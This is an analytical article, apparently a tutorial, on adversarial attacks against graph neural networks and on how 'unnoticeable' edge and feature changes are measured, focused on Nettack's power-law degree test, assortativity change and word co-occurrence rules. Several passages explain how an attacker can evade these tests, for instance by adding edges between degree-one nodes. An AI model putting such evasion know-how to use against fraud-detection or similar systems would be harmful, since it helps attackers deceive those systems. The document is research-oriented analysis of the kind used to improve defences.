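# Unnoticeable and label-preserving changes to graphs in adversarial attacks on graph neural networks

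## Small changes to graphs: the background

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as papers joined by citations, people joined by friendships, or bank accounts joined by payments. A graph neural network (GNN) makes a prediction about a node by combining that node's features with those of its neighbours. Since 2018, researchers have shown that adding or removing a few edges, or altering a few features, can make a GNN give a wrong answer. They call the altered graph an adversarial example. The term comes from work on images and is meant for changes that an observer would not notice and that leave the right answer the same. A person can check both conditions by looking at a photograph, but it is much less clear how to check them for a graph with thousands of nodes.

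The problem matters most where somebody profits from fooling the model. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, give the example of credit scoring, where fraudsters can fake connections with high-credit customers to evade a detection model. Many published attacks assume that the attacker can rewrite any edge, but *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) cautions that a real adversary may not be able to do this.

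### Graphs and graph neural networks

Two matrices describe an attributed graph. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. Each row of the feature matrix $X$ holds one node's features. In node classification, the classes of some nodes are known, and the model predicts the classes of the others.

Much of the research uses Cora, a citation network of machine-learning papers. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) used a version with 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links, 1,433 features that record which words a paper contains, and seven topic classes. They trained on the labels of only 20 papers per class.

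A toy citation network with six papers is enough to follow the arithmetic. Papers 1 to 4 are about neural networks, and papers 5 and 6 are about theory. The links are 1–2, 2–3, 2–4, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–6. The two features are the words "neuron" and "proof". Papers 2, 3 and 4 contain only "neuron", papers 5 and 6 contain only "proof", and paper 1 contains both. So paper 1 has the row (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) in $A$ and the row (1, 1) in $X$. Because it contains both words, its topic has to be determined from its single link, to paper 2.

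Kipf and Welling's model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is still the usual starting point. Write $\tilde d_v$ for the number of neighbours of node $v$ plus one. A single layer then computes, for each node,

$$h'_v = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{h_u W}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v\,\tilde d_u}}\Big)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $h_u$ is node $u$'s input to the layer, a row of numbers that in the first layer is its row of $X$. $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The sum includes $v$ itself. The square root scales each contribution down when either node has many neighbours. Kipf and Welling stacked two such layers, so the prediction for a paper depends on every paper up to two links away.

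Suppose we apply one layer to paper 1, where $W$ leaves the two numbers unchanged and the larger one decides the class. We then add one link from paper 1 to paper 6.

| | Weight of paper 1's own words | Weight of paper 2 | Weight of paper 6 | Neural-network score | Theory score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 0.500 | 0.354 | none | 0.854 | 0.500 |
| With link 1–6 added | 0.333 | 0.289 | 0.333 | 0.622 | 0.667 |

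One edge has changed the prediction from "neural networks" to "theory". Paper 6 has more weight than paper 2 only because it has fewer links.

A GNN benefits from using a node's neighbours because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class or have similar features. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) gives the usual measure, the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. In the toy network, that is five edges out of six. In Cora it is about 81%, based on the counts in *Open-World Lifelong Graph Learning* (2023) of 8,550 same-class and 2,006 cross-class entries (each link appears to count twice). An attacker can exploit homophily by linking unlike nodes, which gives the model misleading evidence of a kind it has learned to rely on.

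### When and where the attacker acts

An evasion attack changes the graph given to a trained model, while a poisoning attack changes the data before training, so the model learns its weights from the altered graph.

In transductive learning, the model trains on a graph that already contains the test nodes and only has to fill in their missing labels, whereas in inductive learning the test nodes join the graph after training. GraphSAGE, introduced in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017), was an early inductive method. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023), formally define the inductive goal as good average performance on the new nodes that might join the training graph.

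Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, argued that in transductive learning an attack on the test nodes is also an attack on the training data, because the model trains on the whole graph. They therefore regarded poisoning as the realistic case and retrained the model after each attack. Later experiments show only a modest difference between evasion and poisoning for small attacks. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, ran more than 453,000 experiments under one protocol. Zügner and colleagues' attack, Nettack, misled a GCN on 29.6% of targets by evasion and 33.5% by poisoning when it changed one edge per target on Cora.

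An attacker can change the prediction for a node without altering that node's own edges or features. Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target, the node whose prediction the attacker wants to change, from the attacker nodes, whose edges and features the attacker can alter. In a direct attack the target is itself the attacker node, while in an influencer attack the attacker nodes are all other nodes. In the toy network, linking paper 2 to paper 6 would be an influencer attack on paper 1. With two layers, the words of paper 6 would reach paper 1 through paper 2. Influencer attacks succeeded less often than direct ones in their 2018 experiments on a version of Cora, where a GCN classified 90% of the target nodes correctly on the clean graph, 67% after influencer attacks and 1% after direct attacks.

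### Two assumptions taken from images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image $x$ that a network classified correctly, they looked for the smallest change $r$, measured by its length $\|r\|_2$, that made the network give $x + r$ a label of their choice. Against AlexNet, an image classifier, the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 per pixel, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The changed images looked the same as the originals, but AlexNet classified them as ostriches.

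Their account assumes that the change is imperceptible and that a small change "cannot change the object category of an image". The second assumption makes the new prediction an error, because if the object had changed, a different prediction could be correct. The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes two inputs that look identical to the human eye, one of which gets the wrong output.

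With images, people can usually judge at a glance whether a change is unnoticeable and whether it preserves the label, because a change that nobody can see does not alter what the image shows. The two conditions are still separate. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, contrast indistinguishable perturbations, which a human cannot detect, with content-preserving ones, which can be obvious as long as the content survives. They describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture, or films a television screen, to get past an automated copyright filter. Viewers can see the alteration but don't mind it, because they are still watching the same fight.

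A change to a graph can be unnoticeable without preserving the label, and vice versa. Suppose paper 1 is in a network the size of Cora, where the average paper has about four neighbours, and we then link it to 200 other papers on neural networks. Anyone who sorts the papers by number of links will find it at or near the top. Its topic has not changed, and if anything the new links make the topic more certain.

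Suppose instead that the words of paper 1 weakly suggest theory, and only its link to paper 2 makes neural networks the more probable class. If we add a link to a theory paper, the two links cancel out and the words make theory more probable. This would raise the number of links in Cora from 5,429 to 5,430, which nobody looking at the network as a whole would notice. A model that switched to theory would be right, yet a standard robustness test would record a successful attack. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, found such nodes in synthetic graphs, where they could calculate the most probable class before and after the change.

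A node's "true class" here means the class it ought to receive given the graph as it now stands, so adding a link can change it. If someone labels a paper by reading it, an extra citation doesn't change the label, because the paper's topic stays the same. But the model has only the words and links to go on. In other networks, a new link can more plausibly change what the node is. For example, an account that starts sending money to a ring of fraudsters has arguably become a different sort of account.

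### Why the image standard does not carry over

In 2018, Zügner and colleagues gave two reasons why an attacker on a graph cannot simply use the standard for unnoticeable changes to images. One is that edges are discrete. An attacker on an image can change thousands of pixels, each by an amount too small to see. An edge is either present or absent, so the smallest possible change to a graph's structure is adding or removing one edge.

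Their other reason is that a large graph is hard to inspect visually. A user study, *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective* (2020), supports this for ordinary drawings, with dots for nodes and lines for edges. Participants had to find the shortest path between two nodes, and the drawings quickly became less useful for this as nodes and edges increased. Measures of mental effort such as pupil dilation first rose and then fell, presumably because people gave up. Even where a drawing is legible, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, point out that whether two graphs "look similar" may be vague and subjective. They conclude that the field needs numerical measures of noticeability.

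Some changes to a graph are still noticeable to some observers. Whoever wrote paper 1 would notice a second entry in a reference list that used to have one, but the operator of the database, who holds the whole network and never reads the lists, would not. Anyone who can see can be the observer for an image, but calling a change to a graph "unnoticeable" means little unless we specify the observer or the test.

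Jin and colleagues add that nodes are not independent of one another. Altering a photograph leaves other photographs unchanged, but an attack on one node can also affect others. In the toy network, the link between papers 1 and 6 was an attack on paper 1, but it also raised the neural-network score of paper 6 from 0 to 0.333.

Most nodes have few neighbours. *Investigating and Mitigating Degree-Related Biases in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) reports that 96.45% of nodes in Cora and 97.53% in Citeseer, another citation network, have a degree (number of neighbours) below 11. *Mitigating Degree Bias in Graph Representation Learning with Learnable Structural Augmentation* (2025) describes this long-tailed pattern, in which a few nodes have very many links, as common in real graphs, and notes that nodes with few links receive little information from their surroundings. A single edge may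 therefore be half of a paper's recorded connections, whereas a single pixel is a negligible part of a photograph.

### The edge-count budget

What most researchers do in practice is count. If $A'$ and $X'$ are the matrices after the attack, the attacker has to satisfy

$$\sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| + \sum_{u,i} |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| \le \Delta$$

The first sum runs over pairs of nodes and counts edges added or removed. The second runs over nodes $u$ and features $i$ and, where features are 0 or 1, counts altered feature entries. Researchers call the budget $\Delta$ an $L_0$ budget because the $L_0$ "norm" of a table of differences is its number of nonzero entries. Since every entry of $A$ is 0 or 1, each edge change has size one, and the sum of the sizes equals the number of changes. An attacker on edges therefore can't trade a few large changes for many tiny ones, as an attacker on an image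 can. The limit may apply to the whole graph (a global budget) or to each node (a local budget). Authors often state a global budget as an attack rate, which is the number of edge changes as a share of the original edges.

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues call this count the de facto standard. It is easy to state and enforce, but the same number of changes matters much more at some nodes than at others. For example, if all of a paper's neighbours share its topic, three edge changes can alter its neighbourhood far more when it has 2 neighbours than when it has 100.

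| Three changes | Paper with 2 neighbours | Paper with 100 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Add three links to another topic | 2 of 5 neighbours share its topic | 100 of 103 share its topic |
| Remove two links, add one to another topic | 0 of 1 shares its topic | 98 of 99 share its topic |

Three changes are enough to give the small paper a majority of neighbours from another class, either by adding three neighbours or by removing its two existing ones and adding one. The same number of changes has little effect on the large paper. In general, a node whose $d$ neighbours all share its class needs $d + 1$ changes before neighbours of another class form a majority, whatever the mix of additions and removals.

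Experiments show the same dependence on degree once the budget is taken into account. Zügner and colleagues (2018) allowed $d + 2$ changes for a target of degree $d$, because they had seen that well-connected nodes are harder to attack. With that budget, only 0.3% of targets with one to five neighbours kept a correct prediction under Nettack, and only 5% of those with 100 or more. Ngo and colleagues instead used budgets of one to five changes regardless of degree. On undefended models, attacks then succeeded on just 5% to 28% of high-degree targets, while low-degree targets remained vulnerable. The two studies also differ in other ways, but the budget probably explains most of the gap. A budget of $d + 2$ is always one more change than it takes to overturn a unanimous neighbourhood, so some of Nettack's successes in the 2018 study may be cases where the class should have changed.

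Zügner and colleagues doubted that a budget $\Delta$ alone would keep a changed graph realistic, especially when the budget has to be large. They therefore also required the distribution of node degrees across the whole graph to remain similar to the original after the attack.

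## Keeping the degree distribution the same

Zügner and colleagues chose to preserve the degree distribution because they considered it the most prominent characteristic of a graph's structure, and they argued that two networks with very different distributions are easy to tell apart. To keep the distribution from changing noticeably, Nettack applies a statistical test to every candidate edge change.

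The test assumes that degrees follow a power law, meaning the probability of degree $d$ is proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how quickly large degrees become rare. With $\alpha = 2.5$, for example, doubling the degree makes it about 5.7 times less likely. The test checks whether one exponent describes both graphs or each graph needs its own.

### How the test works

Let $G$ be the original graph and $G'$ the changed one. The test ignores nodes with fewer than $d_{\min}$ neighbours, because real data usually follow a power law only above some minimum. Nettack's paper does not state the value of $d_{\min}$, but GreatX, a software library that includes the test, sets it to 2. Write $n$ for the number of counted nodes and $R$ for the sum of the natural logarithms of their degrees. The exponent is then approximately

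$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{R - n\log(d_{\min} - \tfrac12)}$$

This estimate comes from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman's *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007). They treated whole numbers as continuous values rounded to the nearest integer, which is why the formula contains 1/2.

The next step is to calculate a log-likelihood $l$ for each graph, which measures how well a power law with the fitted exponent accounts for the degrees. The test does this three times: for $G$, for $G'$, and for the two lists of degrees pooled into one. The final statistic is

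$$\Lambda = 2\,\big[\,l(G) + l(G') - l(\text{pooled})\,\big]$$

If $\Lambda$ is near zero, giving each graph its own exponent hardly improves the fit. Nettack accepts a change only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004. It always compares the new graph with the original, so the test measures the combined effect of all changes so far.

### Why the cut-off is 0.004

For two large, independent samples from the same power law, $\Lambda$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Statisticians usually conclude that the samples come from different laws if the p-value is below 0.05, which corresponds to a $\Lambda$ above 3.84. Zügner and colleagues instead set the critical p-value to 0.95, which gives the cut-off of about 0.004 for $\Lambda$.

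The usual critical value of 0.05 limits false alarms, in which the test separates two samples that share a distribution. Someone looking for tampering would worry more about missing a manipulated graph. The authors could not easily calculate the probability of a miss, but misses generally become rarer as false alarms become more common, so they accepted a very high rate of false alarms. If we drew two lists of degrees independently from the same power law, this test would flag the pair 95% of the time.

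The test comes from Bessi (2015), *Two samples test for discrete power-law distributions*, and an example in that paper shows how strict Nettack's cut-off is. Bessi drew two samples of 100,000 values from a power law with exponent 2 and obtained $\Lambda = 0.0065$, with a p-value of 0.94. Bessi correctly concluded that the samples come from the same power law, but they would fail under Nettack's rule.

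### An error in the printed formula

Nettack's paper prints the log-likelihood as

$$l = n\log\alpha + n\alpha\log d_{\min} + (\alpha + 1)R$$

The plus sign before the last term should be a minus sign. High degrees are rare under a power law, so a higher degree should lower the likelihood, but with the plus sign it raises the likelihood. The mistake appears to come from Bessi, whose likelihood divides by $x_i^{\alpha+1}$ for each value $x_i$. Taking logarithms turns that division into a subtraction, but Bessi's next line has a plus sign.

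There is also a smaller problem. Bessi's likelihood describes a power law with exponent $\alpha + 1$, whereas the estimate $\hat\alpha$ is the exponent itself. The formula of Clauset and colleagues has $\alpha - 1$ and $\alpha$ where Nettack's has $\alpha$ and $\alpha + 1$. The form that matches the estimate, with the same half subtracted from $d_{\min}$, is

$$l = n\log(\alpha - 1) + n(\alpha - 1)\log(d_{\min} - \tfrac12) - \alpha R$$

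One can check this by setting its derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero, which gives back $\hat\alpha$.

The error has spread to software. DeepRobust, another library of attacks and defences, uses the plus sign in its version of the test, which is partly adapted from Nettack's code. GreatX contains two versions in one file, one with a minus and one with a plus, and both keep $\alpha$ and $\alpha + 1$. Two researchers who report using "the Nettack constraint" may therefore have enforced different limits.

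### The test depends on two numbers

The estimate and the log-likelihood depend on the degrees only through $n$ and $R$. Zügner and colleagues used this to speed up the attack. A new edge changes the degrees of only two nodes, so Nettack can update $n$ and $R$ for each candidate edge in constant time.

But this also means that the test can fail to distinguish very different distributions. Suppose a third of the nodes in one graph have degree 2 and the rest have degree 6, while in another graph two thirds have degree 3 and the rest have degree 8. If the graphs have the same number of nodes, their sums of log-degrees are equal, because $2 \times 6 \times 6 = 3 \times 3 \times 8$, and so are their numbers of edges, because $2 + 6 + 6 = 3 + 3 + 8$. $\Lambda$ is exactly 0, even though the two graphs have no degree in common.

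In its corrected form, the test has a simple interpretation. Let $a = R/n - \log(d_{\min} - \tfrac12)$, which is the average log-degree measured from a fixed floor. For small changes,

$$\Lambda \approx \frac{n}{2}\Big(\frac{a' - a}{a}\Big)^2$$

where $a'$ is the value for the changed graph. So $\Lambda$ measures how far the average log-degree has moved, and changes that push it in opposite directions cancel out.

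### A worked example

For a graph with 2,000 counted nodes, an estimated exponent of 2.5 and $d_{\min} = 2$, $a = 1/1.5 \approx 0.667$ and the average log-degree is about 1.07. Joining two nodes of degree 5 raises both to degree 6 and increases $R$ by $2\log(6/5) \approx 0.365$. The table gives $\Lambda$ as we add more such edges, each between a fresh pair of nodes.

| Edges added | Corrected formula | Only the sign corrected | As printed |
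|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0007 | 0.0011 | 0.0028 |
| 4 | 0.0012 | 0.0020 | 0.0049 |
| 5 | 0.0019 | 0.0032 | 0.0077 |
| 6 | 0.0027 | 0.0046 | 0.0111 |
| 7 | 0.0037 | 0.0062 | 0.0151 |
| 8 | 0.0048 | 0.0081 | 0.0197 |

The corrected formula allows seven edges, as does the exact likelihood for whole numbers, which Clauset and colleagues also give. Correcting only the sign allows five, and the printed formula allows three. The printed formula is therefore stricter than the authors intended, and with $d_{\min} = 2$ this is true for any exponent between 2 and 3. Attacks that succeeded under the printed formula would have been allowed more changes under the corrected one.

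An attacker can easily get around the seven-edge limit by joining pairs of degree-one nodes. These nodes are below $d_{\min}$, so the test does not count them until a new edge raises their degree to 2. Their log-degree is then 0.69, well below the average, so they pull the average down. After the seven edges above, one edge between two such nodes cuts $\Lambda$ from 0.0037 to 0.0018, and a second cuts it to 0.0006. Each one offsets about two edges between nodes of degree 5, so the attacker can keep adding edges as long as there are degree-one nodes left to join.

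Even adding an edge between a node of degree 5 and a node of degree 1 lowers $\Lambda$ slightly, from 0.0037 to 0.0031. In a direct attack, the attacker can use this by connecting the target itself to a poorly connected node of another class. Deleting edges between well-connected nodes also lowers $\Lambda$ when additions have raised it.

An attack on a single node may not need any of this. Nettack's budget of $d + 2$ changes is seven for a target of degree 5. If the attacker uses all seven to add links to nodes of degree 5, $\Lambda$ reaches only 0.0026 by the corrected formula. The increase is smaller than in the table because the target's log-degree grows more slowly with each extra link. The test would therefore permit this attack, even though it more than doubles the target's number of neighbours.

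The limit also depends on the size of the graph. If the exponent stays the same, the number of edges needed to reach the cut-off grows with the square root of $n$. A graph with 200,000 counted nodes would allow 73 edges between nodes of degree 5, while ours allows seven. The limit becomes stricter as a share of all edges, but 73 edges are more than enough to attack a typical node.

### What the constraint costs an attacker

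Nettack chooses its changes greedily. It trains a simplified GCN without the nonlinear step, then repeatedly scores every permitted edge or feature change by its effect on the target's prediction and makes the best one, until the budget runs out. Before each choice, the degree test rules out some edge changes, and a separate test restricts feature changes.

Zügner and colleagues ran the attack with and without these constraints on a version of Cora with 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges. The constrained attack still made the simplified model misclassify its targets, with about three changes on average. Without the constraints, $\Lambda$ rose steadily as the attack went on. So the test changes which edges the attacker picks, but the attacker still finds ones that work.

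They then trained other models on the attacked graphs. For each of five random splits of the data, they chose 40 targets that the simplified model had classified correctly: the ten it was most confident about, the ten it was least confident about, and 20 at random. The table gives the share of targets that each model classified correctly before and after a direct attack. The column network is another neural network for graphs, and DeepWalk learns from the edges alone. PolBlogs is a network of political blogs.

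| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 90% → 1% | 88% → 2% | 93% → 6% |
| Column network | 84% → 17% | 76% → 20% | 92% → 47% |
| DeepWalk | 82% → 2% | 71% → 1% | 63% → 6% |

For comparison, the GCN still classified 61% of the targets on Cora correctly after they were linked to random nodes of other classes. Most of the damage therefore came from choosing the edges well, and the degree test did little to prevent that. Nettack's direct attacks also did substantial harm when it had access to only the 10% of Cora nearest to the target.

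These attacks each targeted one node. The constraint should be harder to satisfy in a larger attack, which makes many more changes to the same graph. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) tested this with Metattack, a poisoning attack on accuracy across the whole graph. Metattack estimates how changing each entry of the adjacency matrix would affect the model's error after training. It then makes the permitted change with the largest estimated effect, and repeats.

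On Citeseer, they compared Metattack with and without the degree test and found that the test did not significantly limit the damage. With the test, changing 5% of the edges raised a GCN's error rate from 28.5% to 34.6% on Citeseer and from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora. They concluded that researchers should always enforce the test, because it makes attacks less noticeable and barely weakens them.

Metattack could change 5% of Citeseer's edges, about 188 changes in a graph of 2,110 nodes, without exceeding the limit, although seven edges used it up in the worked example. This was probably because some changes offset others. On Cora, about 81% of Metattack's changes were insertions and 19% were deletions, and the new edges tended slightly to involve nodes of low degree. Both patterns would keep $\Lambda$ low. Zügner and Günnemann did not test whether the constraint produced these patterns or the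 attack would have favoured such edges anyway.

Another reason I would be cautious about their conclusion is that a constraint that does not weaken the attack may be measuring something the attack does not rely on. In the Cora experiment, 71% of Metattack's changes were new edges between nodes of different classes. The degree test does not take classes into account. An attacker could rewire a graph so that every node keeps its exact degree but has neighbours from different classes than before, and $\Lambda$ would be 0.

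### Do degrees follow a power law?

Nettack's paper says only that degree distributions often resemble a power law in shape. The test requires more than this, because its chi-squared calibration assumes that the law holds for every counted node.

Clauset and colleagues examined 24 real data sets that other researchers had suspected of following power laws. They found that some were consistent with a power law, and they ruled it out for others. They warned that fitting an exponent does not show whether a power law is a good model for the data. That requires a separate check, which Nettack's procedure does not include.

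Citation data, on which these attacks are usually tested, give mixed evidence for a power law. *Power laws in citation distributions* (Brzezinski, 2014) studied citations to papers published between 1998 and 2002 and rejected the power law for around half of the scientific fields in the Scopus database. It tested only the most highly cited papers, where a power law should be most likely to fit. It also counted only citations received, whereas a paper's degree in Cora includes the papers it cites.

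Starting at degree 2 makes the assumption stronger, because the power law then has to describe almost every paper and not just the tail. It also makes the estimate of the exponent less accurate. Clauset and colleagues found their approximation accurate to about 1% when the minimum was at least 6. With a minimum of 2, it gives about 2.37 for a true exponent of 2.5.

The constraint is still useful. The same bias affects both graphs, so it largely cancels when we compare them, and $\Lambda$ still limits how far the average log-degree can move. But if the degrees do not follow a power law, we can no longer interpret the threshold as a probability, so a critical p-value of 0.95 does not mean that 95% of genuine pairs would fail.

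### Two graphs that share nearly all their nodes

A bigger problem is that Nettack applies a test designed for separate samples to two versions of one graph. Bessi's examples of suitable data are likes on Facebook posts compared with likes on YouTube videos, and the degrees in two separate clusters of a network. Such samples differ by chance even when they come from the same distribution. After an attack, however, nearly every node has the same degree as before, and the attacker caused the differences that remain.

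In the worked example, two independent samples of 2,000 nodes from the same law would typically differ by about 42 in $R$. The cut-off of 0.004 corresponds to a difference of about 2.7, so independent samples nearly always fail. An edited copy starts from a difference of zero, and each edge added between nodes of degree 5 increases it by 0.365. Any copy with few or no such edits therefore passes easily.

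The cut-off therefore limits how far the degree distribution can move in total, in units taken from a different problem. Setting it at 0.95 makes it much tighter than the conventional 0.05, which would allow more than 200 such edges if the graph had enough nodes of degree 5. But neither value measures how often a real observer would miss the attack. Even for separate graphs, the distribution of $\Lambda$ is only approximate, because every edge adds to the degrees of two nodes, so the degrees within a graph depend on one another.

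It is also unclear who would run this test. An observer who has the original graph doesn't need statistics, because they can subtract one adjacency matrix from the other and list every changed edge. Calculating $\Lambda$ also requires some record of the original degrees, which many observers won't have. The test best suits someone who kept a summary of those degrees but not the edges, perhaps the operator of a large network who monitors it through a few statistics. For other observers, passing the test is weak evidence that the changes would go unnoticed, and an attacker who knows what they check can adapt to it.

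### Degree assortativity change

Li, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, proposed a measure that takes into account which nodes are linked, as well as how many links each has. Degree assortativity is the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree. Let $M_{ij}$ be the share of edges that run from a node of degree $i$ to a node of degree $j$, counting each edge in both directions, and let $q_i = \sum_j M_{ij}$. The assortativity coefficient is

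$$r = \frac{\sum_{i,j} ij\,(M_{ij} - q_i q_j)}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the distribution $q$. This is the ordinary correlation between the degrees at the two ends of an edge. It is positive if well-connected nodes tend to link to each other, and negative if they tend to link to poorly connected ones.

Degree assortativity change (DAC) is the average relative change in $r$ over a set of attacks, each on a different target $t$:

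$$\text{DAC} = \frac{\text{mean}_t\,|r_G - r_{G'_t}|}{r_G}$$

Li and colleagues calculated it for 1,000 targets per network, with a budget equal to each target's degree. They compared Nettack with GradArgmax, an earlier attack that follows the gradient of the model's loss, and with their own method, SGA, which searches only the part of the graph around the target. The table shows the results for direct attacks and the accuracy of a GCN retrained afterwards.

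| Attack | DAC, Citeseer | GCN accuracy, Citeseer | DAC, Cora | GCN accuracy, Cora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.6% | 0 | 83.5% |
| GradArgmax | 0.079 | 13.2% | 0.0029 | 32.6% |
| Nettack | 0.032 | 6.0% | 0.0014 | 2.4% |
| SGA | 0.034 | 3.8% | 0.0017 | 2.1% |

The most effective attacks changed assortativity least. Nettack's changes were the smallest, which Li and colleagues attribute to its degree constraint. But SGA's changes were only slightly larger without such a constraint, so the constraint seems to have made little difference by this measure.

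DAC can detect some changes that leave $\Lambda$ at 0, because rewiring can alter $r$ even if every node keeps its degree. However, DAC values are hard to compare between graphs, because dividing by $r_G$ inflates them when $r_G is close to zero. This may partly explain why Citeseer's values are about 20 times Cora's. As written, the formula also gives a negative number when $r_G$ is negative.

DAC also depends on the size of the graph. On Reddit, a network with 11.7 million edges, SGA cut a GCN's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.4% with a DAC of 0.0000025. The average node has about 100 neighbours, so a typical attack changed about 100 edges at a single node. Someone looking at that node might well notice, but the coefficient for the whole network barely changes because the network has so many other edges.

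Li and colleagues treat a smaller DAC as less noticeable, but they set no threshold for what counts as noticeable. They calculated DAC after each attack and suggested that future attacks could include it in their objective if it took less computation. Choosing a threshold would first require knowing how much $r$ varies without an attack, for instance between snapshots of the same citation network a month apart. A DAC of 0.03 might be noticeable in a network that hardly changes but not in one that gains thousands of links a day.

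## Keeping node features plausible

Neither the degree test nor DAC measures node features. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* that shuffling features among the nodes would preserve the degree distribution but completely change the graph's meaning. In a citation network, for example, a theory paper could keep its reference list but end up with the words of a paper on neural networks. An attacker who alters features, or adds nodes with invented features, therefore needs a separate test to keep those features plausible.

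### Words that have appeared together

Nettack can also change features. In Cora, that means adding a word to a paper's abstract or removing one.

Zügner and colleagues considered requiring each word's overall frequency to stay similar, as they did for degrees, but rejected this because it ignores combinations of words. If two words that have never shared an abstract appear together once, the frequencies hardly change, but a reader may well notice the odd pair. A full statistical test of combinations would need a model of how all the words occur jointly, which they considered intractable, so they used a fixed rule with no p-value.

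The rule uses a second graph, in which the nodes are words. An edge joins two words if at least one paper in the original data contains both. Suppose a walker starts at a randomly chosen word of paper $u$ and takes one step along a random edge. The probability of reaching word $i$ is

$$p(i \mid S_u) = \frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j \in S_u} \frac{E_{ij}}{d_j}$$

Here $S_u$ is the set of words originally in the paper, $d_j$ is the number of different words that have appeared with word $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ have appeared together and 0 otherwise. The probability $p$ is highest when $i$ has appeared with every word in the paper. Nettack allows the addition if $p$ is more than half of that maximum.

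For a paper with two words, $a$ and $b$, which have appeared with 4 and 10 other words respectively, the maximum is $\tfrac12(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{10}) = 0.175$, so the threshold is 0.0875.

| The new word has appeared with | $p$ | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| both $a$ and $b$ | 0.175 | yes |
| $a$ only | 0.125 | yes |
| $b$ only | 0.05 | no |

The rule amounts to giving each word $j$ in the paper a weight of $1/d_j$ and allowing a new word if the words it has appeared with hold more than half the total weight. Zügner and colleagues intended words that appear with almost everything, such as "result", to have little weight, because having appeared with them is weak evidence that a new word fits. But a single unusual word can then outweigh all the others combined. Suppose nine words in a paper have each appeared with 500 other words, and a tenth has appeared with 50. The nine have a combined weight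 of 0.018 and the tenth has 0.02, so a new word that has appeared only with the tenth would pass, while one that has appeared with all the other nine but not the tenth would fail.

The rule also allows some of the odd pairs it was meant to exclude. In the table, the word that has appeared only with $a$ passes, and adding it creates a new pair with $b$. Nettack also compares each added word only with the paper's original words, so an attacker can add two words that each pass but have never appeared together.

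Nettack's test gives the same result whether two words have appeared together in one paper or in hundreds. In the toy network from the background section, paper 1 is the only one that contains both "neuron" and "proof". Because of that one paper, $p = 1$ for adding "proof" to papers 2, 3 and 4, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so an attacker could make all three additions. If paper 1 contained only "neuron", $p$ would be 0 and Nettack would forbid them.

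The rule allows any removal within the budget, because removing a word cannot create a new pair. But missing words can also make a paper look odd. The rule would allow the attacker to delete "neuron" from paper 2, which would leave the paper with no words. In a real abstract, the attacker could delete exactly the words that identify the topic.

### Which words the attacker chooses

Zügner and colleagues listed the ten words that Nettack changed most often in each class, with and without the rule. The table gives the first five for each of three classes. The number after each word is how often it originally occurred in that class.

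| Class | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | probabilistic (25), probability (38), bayesian (28), inference (27), probabilities (20) | efforts (2), david (0), averages (2), accomplished (3), generality (1) |
| Theory | driven (3), increase (8), heuristic (4), approach (56), describes (20) | designer (0), assist (0), disjunctive (7), interface (1), driven (3) |
| Probabilistic models | difference (2), solve (3), previously (12), control (16), reported (1) | calls (1), chemical (0), unseen (1), corporation (3), fourier (1) |

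They concluded that the rule makes the changes more subtle, since a word like "david" in a neural-network paper or "chemical" in one on probabilistic models would be easy to notice. The numbers mostly support this, although the rule still allowed some rare words, such as "reported". The rule checks whether words have appeared together anywhere in the network, possibly in papers of another class.

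The words in the first row are less reassuring about whether the label is preserved. "Probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference" fit into a neural-network abstract, but they are also typical of another Cora class, probabilistic models. A paper that gains several of them may really have moved towards that class. Adding "david" would look strange but would not change the topic. For this class, at least, the rule seems to have led the attacker to choose plausible words that could change the correct class over odd words that would not. Zügner and colleagues did not check whether the altered papers still belonged to their original classes.

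In the experiments, changing edges alone did more damage than changing words alone, and changing both did the most. The co-occurrence rule works only for features that are either present or absent. Many later data sets describe each node with continuous numbers, nearly all nonzero, so it makes little sense to ask which features have occurred together.

### Resemblance to neighbours

A node's features can be plausible by themselves and still not fit with those of its neighbors. Chen and colleagues give the example of medical papers that suddenly cite many papers on linguistics. They studied graph injection attacks, in which the attacker adds fake nodes and links them to real ones without changing the existing nodes or edges. This is often more realistic than modifying the existing graph, because anyone can open a new account on a social network but few can edit other people's friendships.

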